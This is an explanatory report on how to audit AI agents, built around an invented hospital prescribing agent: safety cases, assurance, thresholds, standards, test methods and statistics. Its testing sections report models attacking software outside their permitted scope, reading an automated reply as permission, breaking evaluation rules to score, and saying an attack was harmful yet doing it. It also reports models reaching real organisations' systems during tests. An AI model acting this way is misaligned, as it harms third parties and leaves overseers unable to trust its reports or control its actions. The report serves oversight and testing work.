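The dose claim allows some failures because the agent will sometimes misread a chart, and the pharmacist is there to catch the mistake. If the agent only just met the threshold, with 199 over-limit drafts, and pharmacists caught 95% of them, about 10 a year would still reach a ward. The approval claim allows none, since ordinary software can enforce the rule. (A threshold of none is a standard for the hospital's records. No finite number of tests could prove that a failure will never happen.)

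Even a claim as plain as the one about doses can be read in more than one way. "The limit" could refer to a single dose or to a whole day, and two drafts can each stay below the single-dose limit but together exceed the daily one. An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate for a dangerous drug. Suppose 20,000 of the year's drafts are for insulin and 199 of those exceed the limit. The agent meets its overall threshold while getting almost 1 in 100 insulin drafts wrong. The drafters could prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each group of high-risk drugs. They would also need a measure of doses that are too low, because an agent that halved every dose would almost never exceed a limit but would leave many patients in pain.

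The count does not show why a draft exceeded the limit. The agent may have misread a patient's weight, or it may have read the limit correctly and ignored it. Both belong in the count because both endanger the patient, but someone will have to read the agent's records to find out which fault to fix.

The approval claim has a different weakness, which is that the log records whether a pharmacist clicked "approve" before the order reached the ward, but not whether the pharmacist read it. If the hospital has three pharmacists who each spend eight hours a day only reviewing the agent's drafts, they have about 16 seconds for each one. An auditor could add drafts with deliberate errors in a test version of the software and count how many the pharmacists reject. Without a measure like this, the hospital could meet the claim even if its main safeguard caught few errors.

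To check the agent's reports, the auditor needs a log that the agent can't alter. The stop claim must define a safe point to stop. Suppose the agent is replacing one drug with another, and has cancelled the first but not yet ordered the second. If it stops there, it has obeyed, but the patient may get neither drug. The hospital could require the agent's software to send the pharmacist a list of unfinished changes whenever anyone tells the agent to stop.

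All four claims concern what the agent does. The hospital makes no claim about hidden objectives, which is a much harder matter.

### How a safety case joins claims to evidence

Test results do not show that a claim is true until someone explains why they are the right evidence for it. Engineers in dangerous industries write this explanation as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including healthcare, have since adopted it.

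Many safety cases consist of claims, evidence and arguments. Lee, Zhu and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, evidence as material that establishes facts (such as a test result), and an argument as the reasoning that connects the two. Authors most easily leave out the argument. For example, Feakins and colleagues found that a published template for AI safety cases used evidence to directly support a claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting them.

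For the hospital's approval claim, the argument might begin with the ways in which an order could reach a ward unapproved. The agent could use the emergency release. It could use an account that belongs to somebody else. The ordering software could also fail and send an order that nobody had approved. The hospital then makes a smaller claim about each route and attaches evidence to it:

- The agent's account can't use the emergency release. The evidence is a current list of the account's permissions and a failed attempt to use the release from that account.
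- The agent can't obtain another account. The evidence is a review of the passwords and connections within its reach, and a test in which someone leaves a doctor's password in a fictitious chart.
- The software holds every order until a pharmacist approves it. The evidence is the manufacturer's test record and a monthly comparison of orders on the wards with approvals in the log.

An auditor can challenge this argument in ways that a set of results alone would not allow. A nurse might point out that the hospital prints orders during a network failure, and that nobody has checked whether the printed list includes unapproved drafts. The hospital would then have identified a route that no claim covers, and would know what to test next.

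In this example, the hospital has made the emergency release unavailable to the agent. It could instead have left the permission in place, staged 500 cases and reported that the agent never used it. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI for relying on this weaker support, which treats a system as safe to release because its developer found nothing wrong with it. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They think a safety case should start with the design and continue until the operator retires the system.

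Part of this criticism is hard for AI developers to meet. Lee, Zhu and colleagues write that older safety cases rely on detailed specifications and predictable behaviour, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Evaluators also often lack a correct answer to check the model's output against. The hospital can check doses against its table of limits, but it has no table of the best drug for every patient. It could only argue that the agent chooses drugs no worse than its doctors do, and nobody has formally certified the doctors' choices as a standard. This is a good reason to base the first claims on limits and permissions, as long as everyone understands that good prescribing involves more than these.

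Safety cases can also become a formality. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms a decision somebody has already made. They discuss Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases for advanced AI distort people's judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that preparing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That answers the objection only if the people writing it also record unfavourable evidence, and a hospital that has already paid for its agent has a reason to leave it out.

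Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited third party check each safety case, and that a shared registry store the approved versions. A registry would help hospitals that share a supplier. If one found that a model update had doubled its dose errors, a regulator could look up every other hospital whose safety case relied on the same version.

### A trial of third-party assurance

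Little evidence yet shows how well outsiders can carry out such reviews. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure and tried it on two real systems. They use "assurance" to mean a review, repeated during a system's life, of both how an organisation built the system and what the system does. The review is meant to improve the system.

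Their procedure has four components. A table sets out who should do what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring in use. The reviewer interviews those people using prepared questions, and collects data, code and documents. The reviewer then uses a grading scheme to rate the process and the outcome at every stage on four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Finally, the reviewer fills in a report template, giving the whole system one of four grades and recommending improvements. The lowest grade is for inadequate access. If a mandate used such a grade, the hospital's auditor could record that a supplier had refused to provide evidence, instead of quietly narrowing the audit.

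Two members of the research team tested the procedure. They interviewed four people at a large private firm who had worked on a tool for tagging business documents, and seven people at a public agency who were involved with a tool for allocating housing assistance. The team also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit.

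The interviews uncovered problems that no test of a model would have found. The firm's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. A designer said that the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, one of the tool's users wanted concrete information about its effect on people but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and some interviewees struggled to answer questions about earlier stages. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation has the resources for only one review, it may gain most from an early one. In the invented hospital, that would mean asking, before buying the agent, whether the pharmacists wanted it and had time to check its drafts.

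Most of the experts found the procedure comprehensive and thought professionals could use it, but they had seen only a 10-minute presentation and had not tried it. One called it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three suggested changes for companies that build on someone else's model, such as a separate role for the "integrator", which is the start-up's role in the hospital example.

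One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, which may be the most relevant remark for a mandate. If that is typical, few hospitals or suppliers will volunteer, and a legal duty would have to provide the incentive.

The trial provides less evidence about whether such reviews make AI safer. Kim and colleagues did not collect model performance or other outcome data in the two pilots, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grading of outcomes. They found the experts through personal contacts and referrals, and the firm had already decommissioned its tool. Neither pilot involved an agent that, like the hospital's, had permission to act in other software. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and propose following systems over several years to see whether the recommendations improve them.

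### Who should set the thresholds

Someone still has to decide that 199 over-limit drafts a year are acceptable and 200 are not. The choice is partly technical, because it depends on what agents can achieve and how many errors pharmacists catch, but it is also a decision about how much risk patients should bear.

The developer knows best what its system can do, and could set a threshold for a new product before officials know the product exists. But it also has an interest in choosing a threshold that its system will pass. The Illinois law already gives developers much of the freedom to set their own thresholds. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria rather than only confirm the ones a company has chosen.

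A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, because voters can remove its members. But it acts slowly and is poorly suited to debating technical details, such as those about insulin. It could sensibly prohibit a few things, such as releasing a medication order without human approval, and define which kinds of harm count as critical. If it also set an error rate for every kind of AI system, those rates would be out of date almost immediately.

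A sector regulator can collect reports from many hospitals, compare them and revise a threshold when the evidence changes. It already knows what harms patients, but it would need staff who understand AI. A bank regulator and a hospital regulator might also set conflicting requirements for the same model.

Regulators can also ask the operator to propose a threshold and defend it. Traditional safety cases take this approach, and Feakins and colleagues describe them as part of a goal-setting system of regulation. They object to a proposal to turn arguments from AI safety cases into fixed standards, because the right argument depends on the system and its setting. A children's hospital, for example, might need a stricter dose threshold than one that treats only adults. However, this flexibility makes results harder to compare, and a regulator has to judge each argument separately.

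Standards bodies offer more uniformity. They bring together technical experts, and companies can follow one document in many countries. The EU relies on them heavily. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, then reviews the results. If it accepts a standard, it publishes the reference in the Official Journal. Under the Commission's request for these standards, a high-risk system that meets a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

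By December 2026, this process had produced one standard written specifically to support the AI Act's rules, EN 18286. It describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures by which a company controls and documents its work. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that the standard is not specific to any sector. A company could therefore use it to organise its work on dose errors, but would need another source to determine how many errors are acceptable.

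Other standards are still being developed. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national members for comment in May. Catalogue entries from June list publication dates of January 12, 2027, for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, and May 30, 2027, for its *prEN 18229-1*, on AI system logs. The logging standard matters most for the hospital's claims about approvals and truthful reports, since an auditor can check neither without a reliable log. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the responsible committee has published 18 AI standards and has 35 under development.

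Delays in the standards have already led the European Union to change the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites the delays as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. High-risk duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for the uses the Act lists, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* places medical devices in the later group. If the invented agent counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, its supplier would have until August 2028. If the logging standard appears on its listed date, companies in the earlier group will have about six months to apply it before their duties begin.

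CEN and CENELEC have sped up the work by shortening their procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if national members and other interested parties respond positively to a draft, the organisations may skip the final vote and leave the remaining comments for the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. An objection from a patients' group, for example, could go unaddressed until after companies had begun to rely on the standard.

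The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive this standard-setting is. The consumer organisation ANEC did contribute to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), but patients are more likely to be able to question a regulator or legislator than a technical committee.

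Under a sensible division of responsibility, the legislature would prohibit a few critical failures, and standards bodies would define how to count errors and keep logs. The sector regulator would set the permitted error rates after hearing what developers and hospitals think they can achieve. For the invented agent, the regulator would be answerable for the figure of 1 in 10,000, and for changing it if 199 over-limit drafts a year proved too many.

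## Running the checks: tests, investigation and monitoring

Once the drafters have specified the system and the claims to check, an auditor can start collecting evidence. It usually makes sense to start with the methods that need the fewest resources, because their results help the auditor decide where to use the more demanding ones. The table lists the main methods roughly from least to most demanding.

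| Method | What goes in | What the auditor does | What comes out | Access needed | Claims it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Policies, permissions, test records, change history | Compares them with each other and with the claims | Gaps and contradictions | Outside-the-box | Procedures and permissions |
| Scripted scenarios | Fixed cases with a stated rule | Runs each case many times | A failure rate for each case | Behavioural, plus the action log | Specific rules, such as human approval |
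| Adversarial testing | A suspected weakness | Varies the situation until the system fails or time runs out | Examples of failure | Behavioural | Whether a failure can happen |
| Automated auditing | Short descriptions of situations | Has one model test another and a third score the result | Scored transcripts | Behavioural; grey-box helps | Broad tendencies, such as deception |
| White-box investigation | Weights, activations, sometimes training data | Looks for internal signs of a behaviour | Hypotheses to test | White-box | Hidden objectives, in part |
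| Monitoring in use | Records of real work | Searches the records and reads a sample | Incidents and near misses | The deployer's logs | Behaviour in actual service |

### Documents and scripted scenarios

Document review can look like a formality, but it can reveal a fault before any test has run. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on simulated networks to measure their skill at cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, whose model took part, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI had also switched on live internet access so that the agents could download tools. Nobody had told them what they could and couldn't use it for, and some of them went on to act against real people and organisations. AISI identifies the omission as a possible contributing cause.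 A reviewer who had gone down the list of permissions and asked for the rule governing each one would have found that this one had no clear rule. (In the invented hospital, the same question would lead straight to the emergency release.)

Documents record what people planned and did, but the agent may behave differently, so the auditor next tests it in staged situations. In a scripted scenario, the tester fixes the agent's instructions, its tools, the rule it must follow and the action that counts as breaking that rule, then runs the same case many times. If the tester changes only the model between two rounds, a large difference in the results probably comes from the model. Scripted scenarios therefore suit testing specific rules and rechecking a system after an update.

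Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that auditors need deeper access, but they accept that tests of behaviour are enough to measure bias or robustness, or to show that a system has a particular ability. They consider such tests insufficient to show that a system has no hidden objective.

The score alone can mislead even in a simple test. In UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated system within set rules. All five models AISI examined broke the rules in some runs, The Decoder reports. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A tester who recorded only whether the model found the string might have credited it with skill it had not shown. To catch such cheating, AISI has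 people read transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes.

### Automated auditing agents

A scripted scenario covers only what its author thought of. Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, is more flexible. The tester starts from a suspected weakness and keeps changing the situation, perhaps by adding a deadline or making an instruction ambiguous, until the system fails or time runs out. Because the tester is looking for failures, the share of attempts that make the system fail is a poor estimate of how often it fails in ordinary work.

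People do this slowly. In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source tool that automates much of the job. The company has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit with Petri has three stages:

1. A person writes a "seed", a short instruction that describes a situation to explore. The documentation for the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, offers more than 170 ready-made seeds.
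2. An "auditor" model turns the seed into a conversation with the model under test, known as the target. The auditor can write the target's instructions, send it messages, invent tools for it and make up what those tools return. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach, as Anthropic explains.
3. A "judge" model reads the transcript and rates it on several scales. People then read the transcripts that look most worrying.

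Because the auditor makes up the tools' results, the target can appear to delete a hospital's records without deleting anything. The method needs only behavioural access, as long as the developer lets outsiders set the target's instructions and tools. A sector regulator could write its own seeds and run them on every supplier's model.

Invented situations often look artificial, though, and a model that notices may behave differently. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied how easily Petri's transcripts could be distinguished from records of real use. They gave the auditor model system instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments. In audits for reward hacking, where a model earns a good score by a trick instead of doing the task, the average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of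 reward hacking did not change significantly. Hospitals and grid operators already have such material for their own agents, so a mandate could require them to give it to the auditor.

The judge model makes mistakes too, and they can distort the result badly when violations are rare. Suppose it reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 10 contain a real violation. It catches 9 of them, but it also flags 2% of the 990 clean transcripts, or about 20. Anyone who trusted the judge would report a violation rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%. An auditor who knows how often the judge catches violations and how often it raises false alarms can correct for both:

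true rate ≈ (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.029 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) ≈ 0.01

To find those two rates, people have to label a sample of transcripts, including some that the judge cleared, without seeing the judge's scores. In this example, only one of the 971 cleared transcripts contains a violation, so someone who read 100 of them would have about a 10% chance of finding it. It is more efficient to add transcripts with known violations and count how many the judge misses. UK AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing model judges while using them to answer a research question.

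The auditor has to repeat this calibration when the target changes, because a judge that worked on one model can fail on the next. AISI found this with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model whose written reasoning was very different from that of earlier models. When AISI's tools read whole transcripts, they sometimes missed places where Astra had identified its environment as simulated. Researchers then had the tools assess each message separately.

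### The UK government's test of GPT-6 Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested Astra before its public release, using an internal version of Petri. A supply-chain attack means tampering with software that the intended target relies on. In recent tests, models had attempted such attacks on real projects without authorisation, and AISI wanted to know how readily Astra would do the same.

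The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios, each built around a difficult cybersecurity exercise. The instructions listed the networks Astra was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet. In the simulation, however, someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Every earlier attempt had failed, and most scenarios began with a summary of those attempts, because long-running agents often work from such summaries.

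AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the tools and the outside world, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity, to see what Astra itself would attempt. The researchers could read Astra's full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

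Souly and colleagues classified each run into one of five stages by how far it had gone. In the first two, the model studied an outside software project and prepared an attack privately. The other three had effects outside the permitted scope, the most severe being an attempt to deliver malicious code to the project. Astra attempted this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds, because models sometimes reached the turn limit at an earlier stage. They tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

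AISI looked more closely at the 10 scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early tests. In 82% of those runs Astra asked the operator for permission to do something specific. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. Sometimes it did so after writing that the message was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking first doesn't make an agent much safer if it can take any reply as a yes. If a developer claims that a human approves an action, the auditor should therefore check that software blocks the action until a person has approved it.

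The wording of the rule also made a large difference. When AISI added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number of runs that reached the most severe stage in the same 10 scenarios fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. A deployer could make that kind of change in a minute, but 4 in 49 would still be far too many for an agent working on a power grid.

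The main objection to the test is that Astra may have behaved as it did because it had detected that the situation was simulated. It often raised the possibility of a simulation, and sometimes used it to justify its actions. It also described the same targets as real at some points and simulated at others, and sometimes gave false evidence for a simulation. In one case it called a 64-character string fake because it had counted only 63 characters. Souly and colleagues reply that Astra broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real. That is a good answer if the claim being tested is that the model stays within its scope. But 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in real use, where OpenAI's filters would also be on.

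OpenAI, meanwhile, reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be correct. OpenAI based one of its simulations on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, whereas AISI chose hard exercises that resembled known incidents. A model could get better at staying within scope during everyday work and still become more likely to break rules when every permitted approach has failed. A regulator that receives two results like these should ask which tasks each tester used and which safeguards were on before deciding that either result is wrong.

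AISI later gave the same kind of test to eight models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol, close to the earlier ones. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. AISI can't say how much of that improvement is real, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test.

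### Looking inside the model

White-box investigators can study a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They can record its activations while it works, look for patterns that accompany a particular behaviour, or alter the activations and see what changes. They hope to find an objective that never appears in the model's conversations.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues used an auditing game to test whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

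Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as support for tools that examine a model's internals. But the successful teams also had the training data, so the game does not show how much access to the weights helped them. An auditor who could choose only one might do better with the data. With one model and four teams, the experiment was also too small to show how often such an investigation would succeed.

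*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger successor, with 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

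An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the investigations. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made 10 guesses, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
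|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many openings of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the target write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Many forced first words for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Altered activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box methods in which a helper model produced a wide variety of prompts. White-box tools helped with some of the easier targets. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations.

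Part of the trouble was the investigator agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool brought up good evidence, the agent could underuse it, fail to separate it from noise or fail to form a hypothesis from it. A stronger model, or a human team like those in the 2025 game, might get more out of the same tools. AuditBench therefore doesn't show that white-box access is useless, but a law that grants this access without requiring skill in using it might achieve little. The successful black-box tools also need more access than an ordinary chat window gives, because they depend on controlling the exact format of the text the model receives.

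The Petri figure is less discouraging than it looks, because an auditor who used both the summaries and chat would have covered more than with either alone. With the summaries, the agent found one behaviour, giving way to users, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. It found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 with chat alone. But even with the best single tool, the agent failed in 42% of investigations, with 10 guesses in each.

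White-box methods may be more useful for narrower questions. Seth and Sankarapu describe an experiment with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Suppose a model gave 100,000 responses, of which 100 were deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of those and raise about 1,000 false alarms. It would be too inaccurate to justify failing the model, but it would leave people about 1,100 responses to read instead of 100,000. Probes require access to the activations and a set of labelled examples, which independent verifiers do not normally have.

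### Monitoring the system in use

Unlike the methods described so far, which examine a system in arranged situations, monitoring examines its real work. For an agent, the basic record is the action log, in which the surrounding software enters each tool the agent used, along with the account, time and result. Deployers normally control that software, so they can collect the log without access to the model's internals.

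Most deployers will have far too many entries for people to read, so they have to choose which to review. A random sample gives a fair picture of common problems but tends to miss rare ones. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which a model had reached real systems, and found them in 6 of 141,006 runs, as the software developer Willison (2026) reported from its disclosure. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and an even chance would have required more than 15,000 runs.

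Reviewers therefore also need targeted searches. Software can flag every action that involved an address, account or permission outside an approved list, and reviewers can read those first. The random sample is still worth keeping, because a search rule finds only the kind of problem its author expected.

The log should also include near misses, in which the agent tried something forbidden and a safeguard stopped it, or gave up only because it could not find a way. In the AISI test of eight models, Järviniemi and colleagues examined the reasons models gave when they did not complete an attack. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attempted to deliver malicious code, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Someone who counted only completed violations would rate the two equally, even though GPT-5.5 might well do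 worse where the obstacles were smaller.

Deployers can record many near misses automatically, for instance by logging every refused attempt to use the hospital's emergency release. Staff have to report others, for example when a pharmacist notices that an agent has asked three colleagues in turn to approve the same order. Staff are unlikely to report much if every report counts against their ward, so a regulator should judge a deployer more by how it responds to near misses than by how many it has.

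### Why actions count for more than explanations

AISI's follow-up to its July incident provides strong evidence against relying on an agent's own account of what it did or would do, even though asking for one could save an auditor a lot of work. In the incident, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to include facts showing that the software's maintainer was a real person. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

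With about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, yet even with 16 edits it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. For Mythos 5, at least, a correct answer about the rule was no evidence that it would follow the rule.

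The chain of thought is more informative than an answer to a direct question, but it has similar problems. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

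According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI found that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. The company has added monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools. It says its results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, claims more broadly that AI systems promise to follow a procedure and then don't. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files, and Shin used the tool log to see whether they opened each file individually. No model did so in any of the 60 sessions, though the models had agreed to the procedure in at least 90% of them. However, the prompt for those sessions appears in the paper as "check these files", which doesn't forbid checking them all at once. When Shin told the models not to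 read the files in a batch, four of the six complied in 90% to 100% of sessions. A single correction also fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. The main result may therefore mostly reflect an unclear request, and the models tested are now old.

In another of Shin's experiments, more directly relevant to auditing, nine people read only what the models had written and judged whether the models had followed the procedure. The model had followed it in 15 sessions, but the majority did not correctly identify any of them. Language models did better as judges, but were right only 40% to 53% of the time on average. Scoring from the log agreed with a human reference in at least 95% of cases. The experiment was small and the raters were not experts, but the result is not surprising, because a model's statement that it read every file looks the same whether or not it did.

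If the log and the agent's account conflict, the auditor should therefore believe the log, as long as the agent could not have altered it. The auditor should still keep the account, because a log can show that an agent contacted an outside server but not what it was trying to achieve. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have understood the incident at all without the chain of thought.

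### Keeping the checks from doing harm

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during six runs that had begun as safety tests. The models were meant to attack simulated targets in exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

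The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 also noticed the signs, but reasoned that it must still be in a simulation because the system's date was in 2026. The third model, which is unreleased, stopped. Two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusion until Anthropic contacted them. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, but nobody searched them for such incidents until it began a review in July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident.

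Such tests can be more dangerous than ordinary use, because testers often switch off the safeguards to see what a model would do without them. Anthropic notes that the protections on its public models would have added a layer of defence that was missing in these incidents. A mandate requiring such tests in hospitals and power stations, without regulating how auditors run them, could therefore create new risks to the systems it was meant to protect.

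The first requirement should be to test the agent in isolation, on a copy of the deployer's software with fictitious records and no connection to live equipment. Before each round, auditors should also try to reach an outside address from inside the copy, since Anthropic and its partner seem to have had different ideas of what was connected. Written instructions should cover every permission the agent has during the test. Someone with the power to stop the test also has to watch it as it runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that after its own incident, AISI began building tighter network controls and live monitoring to detect and block harmful activity.

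Testers will still make mistakes. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a test in which AISI misconfigured a simulated network, so two models started with more access to internal systems than it had intended. The error made the results harder to interpret, but the models couldn't reach anyone outside because AISI had turned off the internet for the test.

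## How many tests are enough, and when to test again

The hypothetical hospital claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its agent's drafts exceed the dose limit. Suppose an auditor can run the agent as often as the budget allows in an isolated copy of the ordering software, filled with fictitious patients. The auditor has to decide how many drafts without a failure would support the claim.

### What a clean set of runs can show

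The usual method starts by imagining a bad agent. If the agent's true failure rate is p, one draft stays within the limit with probability 1 − p, and n independent drafts all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor then looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would be a surprise, which by convention means a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

An agent with a failure rate above 3/n would produce n clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. To bring that limit down to 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean runs (exactly 29,956).

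Smaller tests support much weaker claims. If the hospital staged 500 cases with the pharmacist away and the agent never used the emergency release, the upper limit would be 3/500, or 0.6%. If the pharmacist were away for 1,000 orders a year, that result would still be consistent with six unapproved orders a year.

Requiring 30,000 runs without a failure is also harsh on good agents. An agent that exceeds the limit once in 50,000 drafts is five times better than the hospital requires, but it has only a 55% chance of passing. The auditor can give it a better chance by running more tests and allowing a few failures. In every row of this table, an agent that fails exactly as often as the hospital allows has at most a 5% chance of passing.

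| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that an agent failing once in 50,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 78,000 | 93% |

The auditor must choose the row before starting. If an auditor plans for 30,000 runs but will continue to 47,500 after seeing one failure, the agent gets a second chance, and an agent at the limit would pass nearly 8% of the time.

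How practical these numbers are depends mostly on whether software or a doctor checks the drafts. If a draft takes one minute and the auditor runs 100 copies of the agent at once, 30,000 drafts take five hours, and ordinary software can compare each dose with the table of limits. If a doctor had to spend two minutes judging each draft, the same test would take 1,000 hours. Separate thresholds also require more drafts. To show that the agent stays within 1 in 10,000 for insulin alone, the auditor would need 30,000 insulin drafts, which is more than the hospital produces in a year.

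### Why 30,000 runs may be worth far fewer

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the auditor invents 300 patients and runs each one 100 times. If the agent misreads one patient's chart it will probably misread it again, so the hundredth run of that patient adds little. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of runs per patient, and r measures how alike the results for one patient are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With r = 0.2, the 30,000 runs give only as much information as about 1,400 independent runs, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1 in 480. Adding patients would help far more than adding runs for the same patients.

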